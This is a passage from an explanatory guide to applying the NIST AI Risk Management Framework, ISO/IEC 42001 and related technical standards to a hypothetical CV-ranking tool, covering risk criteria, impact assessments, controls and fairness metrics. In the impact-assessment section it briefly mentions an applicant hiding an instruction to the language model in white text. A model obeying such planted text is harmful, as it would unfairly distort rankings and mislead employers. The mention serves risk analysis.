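A more useful claim would name the version, the product and the subcategories covered, and list those left out with reasons. For each subcategory covered, the firm would give a record, the person responsible for it and the date of the last review. The entry for MEASURE 2.11 might cite the test on last year's vacancies, and the entry for MANAGE 1.1 the minutes of the meeting where the chief executive held back the release. An employer's own auditors could then check those records. Some US state laws reward use of the framework,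 so the records may also have legal value.

NIST offers a format for showing progress. A Current Profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, and a Target Profile describes the outcomes it wants to reach. The organisation compares the two to find gaps, then plans how to close them in an order that suits its needs. For example, its Current Profile might show that it tests for bias by sex but not by age, and its Target Profile that it will test for both by June. A customer who sees both profiles learns more than they would from a statement that the organisation aligns with the framework, and can check in June whether it has met the target.

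A firm could also complete the same exercise without changing how it manages risk. A consultant might spend a week on a spreadsheet with 72 rows and write "in place" in each, using policies from a template. The fairness row might link to a single test on 40 CVs, with a risk tolerance that managers approved the day after they saw the result. An employer who only counted documents would be satisfied, since every row had one, even though the firm had never delayed a release or changed the tool because of anything in the spreadsheet.

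Comparing dates is probably the quickest way to tell the two apart. If the firm set its limit before the test, the limit could have stopped the release. Disappointing results are also a good sign, because a firm that tests seriously will sometimes find something wrong. NIST warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. It also says that effective risk management needs accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

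In 2023 NIST had not measured whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy. It listed such evaluations as future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether their own risk management had improved.

### Profiles

Profiles make the framework more specific without changing the Core. Besides the Current and Target Profiles, NIST describes use-case profiles, which apply the functions to one setting, and cross-sectoral profiles, which cover a technology or activity common to many sectors, such as large language models or procurement. NIST prescribes no template, and an operator can write its own profile. One of NIST's examples of a use-case profile is "an AI RMF hiring profile", which would suit the firm exactly. However, the two profile projects that NIST announces on its overview page concern generative AI and critical infrastructure. The firm would have to look elsewhere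 for a hiring profile or write one, perhaps with other suppliers through a trade association. Writing it jointly would have the advantage of requiring competitors to agree on what to test.

NIST released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, in part, as NIST explains, to fulfil an executive order of October 2023. It is a cross-sectoral profile for systems that produce text, images and other content, and it adds suggested actions to the framework for 12 risks. A summary page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists them. Six bear directly on the ranking tool:

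- harmful bias
- data privacy
- information security
- confabulation, in which a model presents false statements as fact
- human-AI configuration, meaning how people and the system work together
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts obtained from other suppliers

Intellectual property, environmental impacts and information integrity matter less to the firm. The other three risks are dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; and information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are mainly problems for the language model's supplier, although the firm may want to know how the supplier handles them.

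The list of risks is most useful for mapping. A firm used to ordinary recruitment software would think of bias and privacy without help, but it might overlook confabulation. If the language model summarises CVs before ranking them and credits one applicant with a degree she never earned, everyone she overtakes loses a place. An accuracy test that only compared the final shortlist with the recruiters' choices could miss this. Human-AI configuration is also easy to neglect, because the problem may lie not in the software but in recruiters who trust the ranking too much to notice a mistake in it.

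According to NIST, the profile helps organisations identify risks and proposes actions that fit "their goals and priorities". Operators get a longer and more relevant list of actions, but they still decide which to take and how well a system must perform.

The critical infrastructure profile is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026 NIST published a two-page concept note that describes what the profile will cover and invites comments. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors concerned. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) say the profile will guide infrastructure operators towards specific practices and then help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers.

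Sheh and Stanley's note gives more concrete examples than anything in the Core. They include autonomous vehicles with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", plant monitoring that detects when conditions have moved outside the range where testers verified the system, and systems that predict grid or plant stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". The note also refers to the sector's need for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. An engineer can test for that, whereas "valid and reliable" leaves the engineer to work out what to test. Sheh and Stanley also promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps".

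It is not yet clear whether those steps will include pass marks. Infrastructure is a good place to try them, since its engineers already work with performance and reliability requirements, and the profile is supposed to draw on existing guidance. Hiring has fewer such requirements and less guidance to build on. For now the concept note only plans the profile and contains no actions that an operator could apply, so a power company cannot yet accurately claim to follow it.

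### The revision

In the 2023 framework, NIST promised a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. It expected to revise the framework once users had "several years of experience" and research had advanced. Before that revision, the White House called for changes to the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change in its AI Action Plan, an instruction NIST (2026) quotes in a presentation.

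None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change. The closest is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. Diversity does appear, in the third category of Govern, which covers "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and in MAP 1.2, which refers to demographic diversity. The Govern category has two subcategories. GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, and GOVERN 3.2 covers defining roles for people who work with AI systems and oversee them. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would also remove GOVERN 3.2 unless it moved that entry elsewhere.

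For the firm, much depends on how NIST treats fairness. MEASURE 2.11 does not use the words that the White House objected to, and fairness is one of the seven characteristics, so a narrow edit would leave both alone, though a broader one might change them. Neither edit would change the firm's legal duties, which GOVERN 1.1 calls for it to understand and manage. The Generative AI Profile could be more exposed to edits than the framework because its list of risks includes information integrity and environmental impacts, but the instruction as NIST quotes it refers only to the framework.

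Public progress on revising the framework has been slow. In March 2026 NIST listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its future work. In August the framework's pages on NIST's resource centre still carried the notice that "a revised version is in progress". On the home page of its AI programme, last updated on 30 September, NIST announces new work on evaluation but no new framework. It has released other documents in the meantime, including a 9 November draft report on attacks against machine-learning systems (NIST, 2026). NIST had announced no revised AI RMF by the second half of November 2026, so version 1.0 is still the one to apply.

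Readers who find a "version 2.0" on another website should check it against NIST's own pages. Under the numbering scheme in the 2023 text, NIST changes the first number only for a major revision and the second for a minor one, so if NIST only removed a few references, the new version should be 1.1 rather than 2.0. NIST also promised a table recording the date and description of every change.

Until then the firm can make the change easier by recording which version of the framework its file refers to. If NIST renumbers the categories, a row labelled only "GOVERN 3.2" could point to the wrong outcome. The firm can also keep any practice that NIST removes, such as asking a diverse team to review the fairness results, because the framework is voluntary and does not limit operators to what it lists.

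## Building an ISO/IEC 42001 management system

To claim conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an operator has to meet all the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses establish which processes and records must exist, but leave the operator to work out how to run them. According to the introduction in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can combine accepted frameworks, other standards and their own experience. The firm with the ranking tool could therefore keep whatever it did under the NIST framework and build its management system around that work. ISO plans a guide to implementation, ISO/IEC 42003, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it at an early stage. (European standards bodies adopted the ISO/IEC text of 42001 unchanged in March 2026.)

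| Clause | What every organisation must do | What it fills in for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Determine relevant issues, its roles, interested parties and the scope | Which systems, departments and sites are in scope |
| 5 Leadership | Write an AI policy; assign responsibilities | The principles in the policy; who holds each role |
| 6 Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives; assess and treat risks; assess impacts; write a statement of applicability | The criteria, methods, objectives and controls |
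| 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents | What counts as competent; how much to write down |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans; repeat the assessments | The intervals; which changes are significant |
| 9 Evaluation | Monitor, audit internally, hold management reviews | What to measure, how and how often |
| 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | The corrective action |

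### Context and scope

Under clause 4, the firm identifies the issues that affect its management system, such as discrimination law or its contract with the model company. It sets the system's boundaries and documents them as the scope. Nothing outside the scope has to meet the standard. When an organisation is part of a larger entity, ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word "organization" only for the part inside the scope, so a company could build a management system for a single department. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* likewise describes the concept of an organisation as flexible.

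*Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, recommends a scope statement that describes the AI roles, systems and activities, specifies the departments and locations, and lists the factors that influenced the choice of scope. The supplier of an applicant-ranking tool could write: "Development, testing, supply and support of the applicant-ranking tool by the data science, engineering and support teams at head office, as a provider of AI and a customer of a model supplier." An employer that buys the tool can see from this statement that it is in scope, which would be unclear if the statement were only "Use of AI at head office".

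When the firm sets the scope, it must consider the issues it has identified and the requirements of its interested parties. "Consider" appears often in the standard and is a weak requirement, because the firm has to show that it thought about applicants but can still draw the boundary where it likes.

### Leadership and policy

Clause 5 requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. None of these requirements concerns fairness, safety or any other particular quality, so a policy containing only general promises could meet them.

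Annex B recommends more, including principles to guide all the organisation's AI work and a process for handling exceptions to the policy. With such a process, the policy can settle in advance who may approve an exception, for example when a salesperson asks to release an update before the fairness test has finished.

Top management must also assign responsibility for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how well it performs. One person can hold both responsibilities. But if that person also runs the product, the chief executive will hear about its problems only from someone with a reason to play them down.

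### Setting risk criteria

The firm needs to decide what it means by risk before it can set criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. A note allows each organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context, such as the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards. *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) compares several definitions. Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC (2024) warn that this difference often causes confusion.

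The definition of risk also affects whose losses the firm considers first. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a woman whom the tool wrongly ranks low enters the risk register because the firm might lose a customer or a lawsuit over her. Under a definition based on harm, the firm would first consider how the ranking harms her.

Clause 6.1.1 requires risk criteria that help the organisation distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess and treat risks, and assess their impacts. It doesn't say what the criteria should contain. Deussen, who edited the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk and worked for Microsoft, lists what they should cover:

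- the kinds of uncertainty that can affect outcomes and objectives
- how to define and measure consequences and likelihood
- factors related to time
- consistency in the use of measurements
- how to determine the level of a risk
- combinations and sequences of risks
- the organisation's capacity

A risk criterion based only on percentages can miss growth in the number of people harmed. The firm accepts a gap of up to ten percentage points between men's and women's shortlisting rates. Suppose that 40,000 qualified women a year apply through the tool. With a gap of exactly ten points, the tool would shortlist 4,000 fewer of them than it would at the men's rate, and the firm would record the risk as acceptable. If the firm doubled its sales, the shortfall would rise to 8,000, but the percentage gap and the verdict would stay the same. If the criterion also included the number of people affected,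 managers would see that the harm had grown.

Combinations of risks are easy to miss because a risk register usually has one row for each risk. The firm could tolerate either a language model that occasionally invents a qualification or recruiters who rarely read past the first ten names. With both, an invented degree can push another applicant out of the top ten, where recruiters are unlikely to see them.

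The standard's one substantial requirement for the method is that repeated risk assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A scale of high, medium and low with no definitions is unlikely to meet this requirement, because two managers can score the same risk differently without either being wrong. The firm could check its scale by asking two people to score the same five risks separately. Large disagreements would mean that the criteria need more work.

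### Assessing the risks

Once the firm has set its risk criteria, it identifies its risks, analyses them, compares the results with the criteria and decides which to treat first. The analysis must cover the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of each risk.

The first step leaves a gap because the standard requires the process to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". A firm whose only objectives are accuracy and uptime might never list the risk that its tool treats women worse.

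ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000 into risk-management guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. According to Deussen, it contains no requirements and provides no basis for certification, so a supplier that advertises a certificate to it is either mistaken or trying to mislead customers. The contents list of the British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), shows about one page on defining risk criteria and three on identifying risks, with annexes on objectives, sources of risk and the AI life cycle.

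ISO/IEC offer "no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018" on the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised, but they go into more detail on involving stakeholders. Stakeholders can point out risks in how an organisation collects data, notice when particular people are outliers in the data, help define fairness criteria and suggest where a system needs human oversight. For example, an organisation for disabled jobseekers could tell the firm that some applicants submit CVs in formats its software reads badly, which the firm's engineers might not discover by themselves.

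Deussen describes the guidance as addressing risks to the organisation, including impacts on individuals, society and the environment.

### Assessing the impact on people and society

Clause 6.1.4 requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the firm determines what the tool's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must take account of the technical and social setting and of the jurisdictions where employers use the tool. Because it does not depend on the firm's objectives, it can reveal harms that the risk assessment would miss. The firm must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

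Annex B recommends asking whether a system affects people's legal position or "life opportunities", and a tool that ranks job applicants does. But a firm using such a tool doesn't have to show its impact assessment to any applicant. Under clause 6.1.4, the firm can make the result available to relevant interested parties "where appropriate", and it defines who those parties are.

In May 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives more detailed guidance but sets no requirements. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". For the firm, this would include recruiters who reject everyone below twentieth place without opening a CV. The definition excludes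 an applicant who hides an instruction to the language model in white text, because applicants aren't the tool's intended users, so the firm would have to deal with that as a security risk.

The draft also recommends considering a new assessment when the system's use, users, data, performance, operating environment or legal setting changes, and completing it before making the change that prompted it. If the firm starts selling its tool to hospitals after years of selling it to retailers, that is a change of sector, even if the software stays the same. The draft includes labour representatives, whom a software firm might not think to ask, among the people who can contribute to an assessment.

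An organisation with dozens of AI systems may not want to assess them all in full. The draft allows for triage, in which a short version of the assessment shows whether a system needs the full one. If the organisation assesses only "high-risk" systems, it should document what it means by high-risk. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that organisations should also set criteria for sensitive and restricted uses, with a process for escalating and approving them. In the draft, a restricted use is one limited by laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies. A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people, and the organisation decides what is significant.

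A firm that has never done an impact assessment may find the material at the back most practical. According to its contents list, the published ISO/IEC edition includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits, advice on combining the assessment with others (such as a privacy assessment), and an example template.

Even a conscientious impact assessment can overlook the people closest to the product. Schellman's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) describes how StackAware, a small consultancy that uses OpenAI's models, carried out its assessment. Schellman, a certification body, wrote the account with StackAware, its client, so it is partly an advertisement for both. The impacts it describes are large and general: scammers could mimic officials' voices, AI could eliminate whole occupations, and training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had reportedly evaporated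 700,000 litres of fresh water. These concerns are real, but a consultancy with few staff can do little about them. None of the published examples covers how a mistake in StackAware's own work might affect a client.

### Treating the risks

For each risk that needs treatment, the firm selects a treatment option, determines the controls that option requires, and then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out a necessary one. This order makes Annex A a check on the firm's reasoning rather than a list to pick controls from.

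ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list the options for treating risk. Deussen gives seven: avoiding the activity, removing the source of risk, changing the likelihood, changing the consequences, sharing the risk, retaining it by informed decision, and taking or increasing it to pursue an opportunity. The last option reflects the approach's origins in general business management. A firm that expands into a new market increases its risk on purpose, and ISO 31000 treats that as a legitimate choice.

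StackAware used the four options that NIST also lists. According to Schellman, it accepted the risk that OpenAI might leak data between customers, as OpenAI had in early 2023, because StackAware was too small to negotiate a separate system. It avoided the risk of model collapse, in which training on AI-generated material degrades a model, by not training models. It relied on OpenAI's indemnities to transfer some of the risk of copyright claims. To reduce the chance that sensitive information would reach other OpenAI customers, it required staff to opt out, wherever possible, of having their inputs used for training.

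These decisions are sensible for a small company, and they show how little such a company may be able to change. StackAware accepted the risk of a leak because it lacked bargaining power, whatever its managers thought of the risk. A leak could also harm clients whose information StackAware had entered.

The firm then writes a treatment plan, and the designated managers approve it and accept any remaining risk. If changing how the tool scores career breaks reduces the gap between men and women from 12 points to 8, the chief executive might accept the 8 points in writing, since they fall within the limit. The standard doesn't specify how senior the designated managers must be, so the firm could designate its head of sales instead.

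### Annexes A and B

Annex A contains 38 controls under nine headings. (It has ten control objectives, because the heading on the life cycle has two.)

| Heading | Controls | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Writing and reviewing the AI policy |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Roles; a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff |
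| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals and on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Specification, testing, deployment, monitoring, logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | User information; reports of harm; incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Responsible use; keeping to the intended use |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

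Every control in Annex A uses "shall", and ISO marks the annex as normative, meaning that it forms part of the requirements. But its first paragraph explains that organisations don't have to use all the controls and can design their own. Clause 6.1.3 does require them to compare their controls with those in Annex A and explain their choices. They must also implement any control they decide is necessary.

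Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control and takes up about half the document. It is normative too, but it almost always uses "should", and organisations only have to consider it. They don't have to explain in the statement of applicability why they ignored any of it. This is a pity, because Annex B contains most of the useful detail. On reporting concerns, for instance, Annex A requires only a process, while Annex B recommends qualified staff, powers to investigate, and protection against reprisals. On a strict reading, a firm could satisfy the control just by setting up a shared mailbox.

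### Three controls in detail

Control A.7.4 comes close to requiring a result. The organisation "shall define and document requirements for data quality" and ensure that the data it uses to develop and operate its system meet them. But the organisation writes those requirements itself. The firm could require its test data to include at least 500 CVs from people over 60, or only that every file opens without an error. Annex B adds that the organisation should consider bias and adjust its data and model until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case", but the firm decides what is acceptable.

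Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document "verification and validation measures" and "specify criteria for their use". Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended purpose. On a literal reading, the criteria cover when and how to use the tests, not the score the system must reach. The control also doesn't require the organisation to run the tests, although A.6.2.5 requires it to ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment.

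Annex B provides some of this detail. Organisations should evaluate the system against documented criteria, which can include acceptable error rates. If the system doesn't meet them, organisations should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies" in its intended use and performance requirements, and decide how to address the effects on people. Under this guidance, the firm could therefore respond to a 12-point gap by revising the performance requirement instead of the tool.

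The control that matters most directly to applicants is A.8.3, which requires the organisation to "provide capabilities for interested parties to report adverse impacts" of the system. A web form would meet this requirement, and neither the control nor its guidance requires anyone to reply, investigate or correct the ranking. Annex B's guidance on internal concerns does include a response within an appropriate time, but it covers the firm's own staff, not applicants.

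All three controls have some value because they oblige the firm to write down what it means by good data, how it tests and where people can complain. The firm's own auditors can then hold it to those documents. But conformity alone doesn't distinguish a careful firm from a lax one.

### The statement of applicability

The firm brings its choices together in the statement of applicability. Clause 6.1.3 requires this document to contain the necessary controls and to justify both inclusions and exclusions. A note to the definition adds that it must reflect all the risks that the organisation has identified. ISO prescribes no layout. Four lines of the firm's statement could look like this:

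| Control | Included? | Justification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Yes | Risk 1: the tool shortlists women less often than equally qualified men | Test plan; results for each release |
| A.7.4 Quality of data | Yes | Risk 4: the test data have too few CVs from people over 60 to reveal unfair treatment | Data requirements; quarterly check |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Yes | Risk 6: the tool misreads a CV and only the applicant can tell | Public form; log of reports and replies |
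| A.9.4 Intended use of the AI system | No | The firm supplies the tool but does not use it | Written confirmation from HR and support |

Clause 6.1.3 doesn't require the last column, but without it a reader has to take every row on trust.

The exclusion needs more explanation than fits in a table. Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to ensure that the AI system "is used according to the intended uses", and its objective concerns the organisation's own use of AI. A sound justification might read:

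> The scope covers developing and supplying the tool but excludes operating it, which employers do. HR and support confirmed in March that nobody here uses it to rank applicants. We treat the risk that employers misuse it (risk 7) through user information (A.8.2) and agreed responsibilities (A.10.2). We will review this exclusion if we start running rankings for customers.

A weak one might read:

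> Not applicable. Customers are responsible for how they use our product.

ISO/IEC 42001 accepts the exclusion of a control where the risk assessment shows that the control is unnecessary, or where outside requirements don't call for it. The weak version shows neither. It may summarize the contract accurately, but it refers to no risk or evidence, and it suggests that nobody asked what happens to applicants when an employer misuses the tool.

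The sound version can also be disproved. If a single support ticket showed that an engineer had run a ranking as a favour to a customer, the firm would have to reinstate the control. The same reasoning applies to the other two controls on use, A.9.2 and A.9.3, so a statement that excluded one and kept the others would need to explain the difference.

The firm could leave out all four Annex A controls on impact assessment, but it would still have to carry out impact assessments, because clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 require them and no organisation can opt out of a clause.

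### Running the system

Clauses 7 to 10 keep the management system going after the planning is done. Under clause 7 the firm decides what its staff need to know, makes sure that they know it and keeps evidence. It also has to control its documents, so that an engineer doesn't test a release against last year's limit. The standard accepts that the amount of paperwork will vary with an organisation's size and complexity. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard lists what organisations typically keep:

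- the AI policy and the scope
- risk assessments, the treatment plan and the statement of applicability
- impact assessments
- records of competence
- monitoring records and event logs
- internal audit reports and the results of management reviews

Clause 8 requires the firm to carry out what it planned, monitor whether the controls work and repeat its assessments. The firm must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur", but the impact assessment at planned intervals or when they "are proposed to occur". The difference could matter if the model company replaces the underlying model overnight without telling anyone. The firm should then reassess its risks because a change has occurred, but since nobody at the firm proposed it, on a literal reading the impact assessment could wait until the next planned date. The difference in wording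 is probably a drafting accident, and a sensible firm would repeat both assessments.

Clause 9 lets the firm decide what to measure but requires it to audit itself. Internal auditors must be objective and impartial, so the head of data science shouldn't audit her own fairness tests. A small firm may have nobody else who understands those tests, so it may need to hire someone. Top management must also review the system at planned intervals and record its decisions. The review must cover audit results, trends in nonconformities and changes in what interested parties need.

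An internal audit has to check conformity with the organisation's own requirements as well as with the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain the ten-point limit, but once the firm makes that limit a condition of release, releasing a tool with a 12-point gap and no approved exception is a nonconformity. A cautious manager therefore has a reason to keep strict limits out of the documents.

Clause 10 covers how a firm responds when it fails to meet a requirement. Suppose an auditor finds two updates that engineers released without a fairness test. Running the missing tests would correct the immediate problem, but the firm also has to evaluate why it happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. It may discover that the release software lets anyone tick "test complete" without attaching a result. The firm would then change the software and later check that the change had worked.

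### Common failures

The worst failure, and the easiest to commit without breaking a rule, would be to limit the scope to the AI assistants that the firm's own staff use for writing code and answering emails, and leave out the ranking tool. Comparing the scope with the firm's price list would reveal this. If the scope omits the product that brings in the revenue and affects the most people, the rest of the paperwork hardly matters. ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), from a certification body, says certifiers must ensure that a client's risk assessment and treatment reflect its activities and extend to the boundaries of the certified scope. This check is useful within those boundaries, but it doesn't bring in a product that the firm has left out.

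A second failure is to reuse the existing IT risk register by adding "AI" to each row, which produces entries such as "AI server outage", "AI data breach" and "AI supplier goes bankrupt". Building on an existing information security system is reasonable, and AIQI notes that firms without one may lack regular reviews and formal risk management. But a register adapted this way covers only failures that harm the firm. It omits the risk that a tool works as its designers intended and ranks women too low. The consequences column usually contains only sums of money and hours of downtime, while clause 6.1.2 also requires the firm to assess consequences for individuals and societies.

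Exclusions without evidence are harder to spot from the statement alone, since "not applicable" is sometimes true. False exclusions often contradict other documents. A firm might exclude the controls on data because "we do not train models", while its engineering blog describes adjusting the model using customers' past hiring decisions. Those decisions could contain the prejudices the controls are meant to catch.

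An organisation can avoid arguments about excluding controls by applying all 38, as Schellman reports that StackAware did. But the standard also requires a justification for each control included. If the justification is always "best practice", nobody can tell which risk a control is supposed to reduce, or notice when it fails to reduce it.

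## Choosing measures and pass marks

The claim "the tool treats men and women fairly" is too vague to test until the firm chooses a measure, a test and a pass mark. Both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave all three choices to the firm. A testable version might read: "Over last year's vacancies, the tool places qualified men and qualified women in the top 20 at rates no more than ten percentage points apart." The firm could instead compare all applicants or look at the top ten, and a tool that passes one version can fail another.

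The cut-off needs particular care because the tool only ranks candidates, and each employer decides how many to interview. One may interview five and another fifty. The gap between men and women can be small at one cut-off and large at the other, so the firm should test several.

"Robust" also needs a measure and a pass mark. For example, a system that ranks job applicants could pass if swapping two neighbouring letters in a CV moves the applicant by no more than three places in the ranking in at least 95% of tests. A recruiter would probably accept that, but neither figure comes from a standard.

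### What the technical standards fix

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) is the basic reference for systems that sort cases into classes, such as "shortlist" and "reject". It defines the usual measures by formula. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists. Precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. For example, if only 10 of 200 applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everybody is 95% accurate.

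The most useful rules in TS 4213 concern test data. Test data must share no samples with the training data, nobody may use them to adjust the model's settings, and they should represent the intended use. Leaks between training and test data can be subtle. In one example, a system learns to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both sets, the system can recognise the voice and score well without learning much about accents. The firm would have this problem if one woman applied for six jobs and her CVs ended up in both sets. In another example, all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, so the system learns to recognise blur.

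TS 4213 covers only classification, so it fits the ranking tool only once somebody has set a cutoff. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026) became a registered draft on 29 May 2026, and ISO/IEC says it will replace TS 4213. It also covers recommendation, which should bring it closer to what the firm sells.

Two documents cover bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes fairness metrics and how to use them. The user divides the test data by group, calculates the metric for each group and compares the results. A system can count as sufficiently fair if the results lie within a "sufficiently small delta", which the user chooses. As a Technical Report, TR 24027 contains no requirements. It also warns that a system can be unbiased by gender and by race separately and still be biased against a combination of the two, so the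 firm should check the results for older women as well as for women and for older applicants.

The final draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to determine "appropriate tolerances for functional correctness" before it evaluates the system, and to justify its acceptance criteria in writing. The criteria must be testable, and any that concern outputs must be quantitative, so "sufficiently fair" would not qualify. If the system works better for one group than another, the organisation has to inform relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It also has to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and they must "indicate whether they are satisfied" with how the system operates. ISO/IEC 42001 gives affected people no comparable role. But under TS 12791 the organisation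 chooses the stakeholders, and the draft sets no consequence if they are dissatisfied.

The draft warns that deterministic ranking "risks amplifying small biases in model scores", which applies directly to the firm. Suppose the model scores a CV half a point lower, out of 100, because it has a woman's name. If 40 applicants score within a point of the cut-off, that half point determines which of them get an interview. The published edition, which ISO/IEC issued in October 2024, keeps a clause on acceptance criteria.

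ISO/IEC has a separate series on robustness. The first part, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network has a stated property. The user models the system, states the property and gets a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A typical property is that the network still labels a picture of a car "car" when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. A proof of this covers only that picture. The firm could hardly use formal methods, because it buys access to its language model and cannot inspect the network it would need to model.

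The third part would suit the firm better. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft describes statistical tests, such as adding typing errors or irrelevant web links to a text and counting how often the output changes. The organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and existing good practice. A system whose performance drops by less than the threshold "shall be considered robust". Under that wording, a system whose performance falls by 39% is robust if the firm set a threshold of 40%, although the firm would have to justify that threshold in its documentation. The draft also has a loophole, because an organisation that sets no threshold at the outset can set one during development, after a baseline evaluation has shown how well its system performs. According to ISO/IEC, voting on the draft has closed, but ISO has not yet published the standard.

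For data quality, TS 12791 refers users to the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 2 provides measures, and part 4 provides a process for evaluating data. The final draft of TS 12791 requires organisations to measure the quality of their training data separately for each group at risk. This applies even if the model isn't given people's group membership, as long as the available data make the group identifiable. For example, a lender that keeps gender out of its credit model can record gender separately for testing.

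ISO/IEC 25059 is more general. It is a quality model, an organised list of characteristics that an AI system can have. ISO describes it as a source of consistent terms and a way to check whether a set of quality requirements is complete. A second edition, *Quality models for AI systems*, is in draft.

| Document | Current edition | Fixes a method? | Fixes a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213, classification | 2022; successor in draft | Yes | Only zero overlap between test and training data |
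| TR 24027, bias metrics | 2021 | No; describes several | No |
| TS 12791, treating bias | 2024 | Yes, but the organisation chooses the metrics | No |
| 24029-1, robustness overview | 2021 | No; describes several | No |
| 24029-2, formal methods | 2023 | Yes | No |
| 24029-3, statistical methods | Draft | Yes | No |
| 5259 series, data quality | Parts 1 and 4: 2024 | Yes | No |
| 25059, quality model | 2023; second edition in draft | No; supplies terms | No |

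### One tool, several verdicts

Suppose the firm tests its tool on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from each of two groups. Experienced recruiters have already judged who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 250 | 150 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 200 | 120 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 50 | 70 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
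| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% |

Equalised odds, one of the metrics in TR 24027, requires both the true and the false positive rates to be equal across groups. The tool passes this test, and therefore two weaker ones from the same report: equality of opportunity, which compares only the true positive rates, and predictive equality, which compares only the false positive rates. A qualified applicant is equally likely to be shortlisted whichever group she belongs to.

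Demographic parity compares selection rates regardless of who was qualified. The tool shortlists 50% of Group A and 38% of Group B, a ratio of 0.76. It therefore fails the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in 1978 US federal guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

An employer may care most about precision, since interviews cost money. One in five Group A applicants on its shortlist is unqualified, compared with more than one in three from Group B. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust every Group B applicant the tool recommends, including the 120 who are qualified. Equal precision is not among the four fairness metrics defined in ISO/IEC TR 24027, so a firm that worked through that list might never compare precision between the groups.

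The firm's risk criteria apply the ten-point limit to equally qualified applicants, which makes it a test of equality of opportunity with a delta of ten. The gap on that measure is zero, which is within the limit. If the criteria had applied the limit to selection rates instead, the 12-point gap would have stopped the release.

### Why the measures conflict

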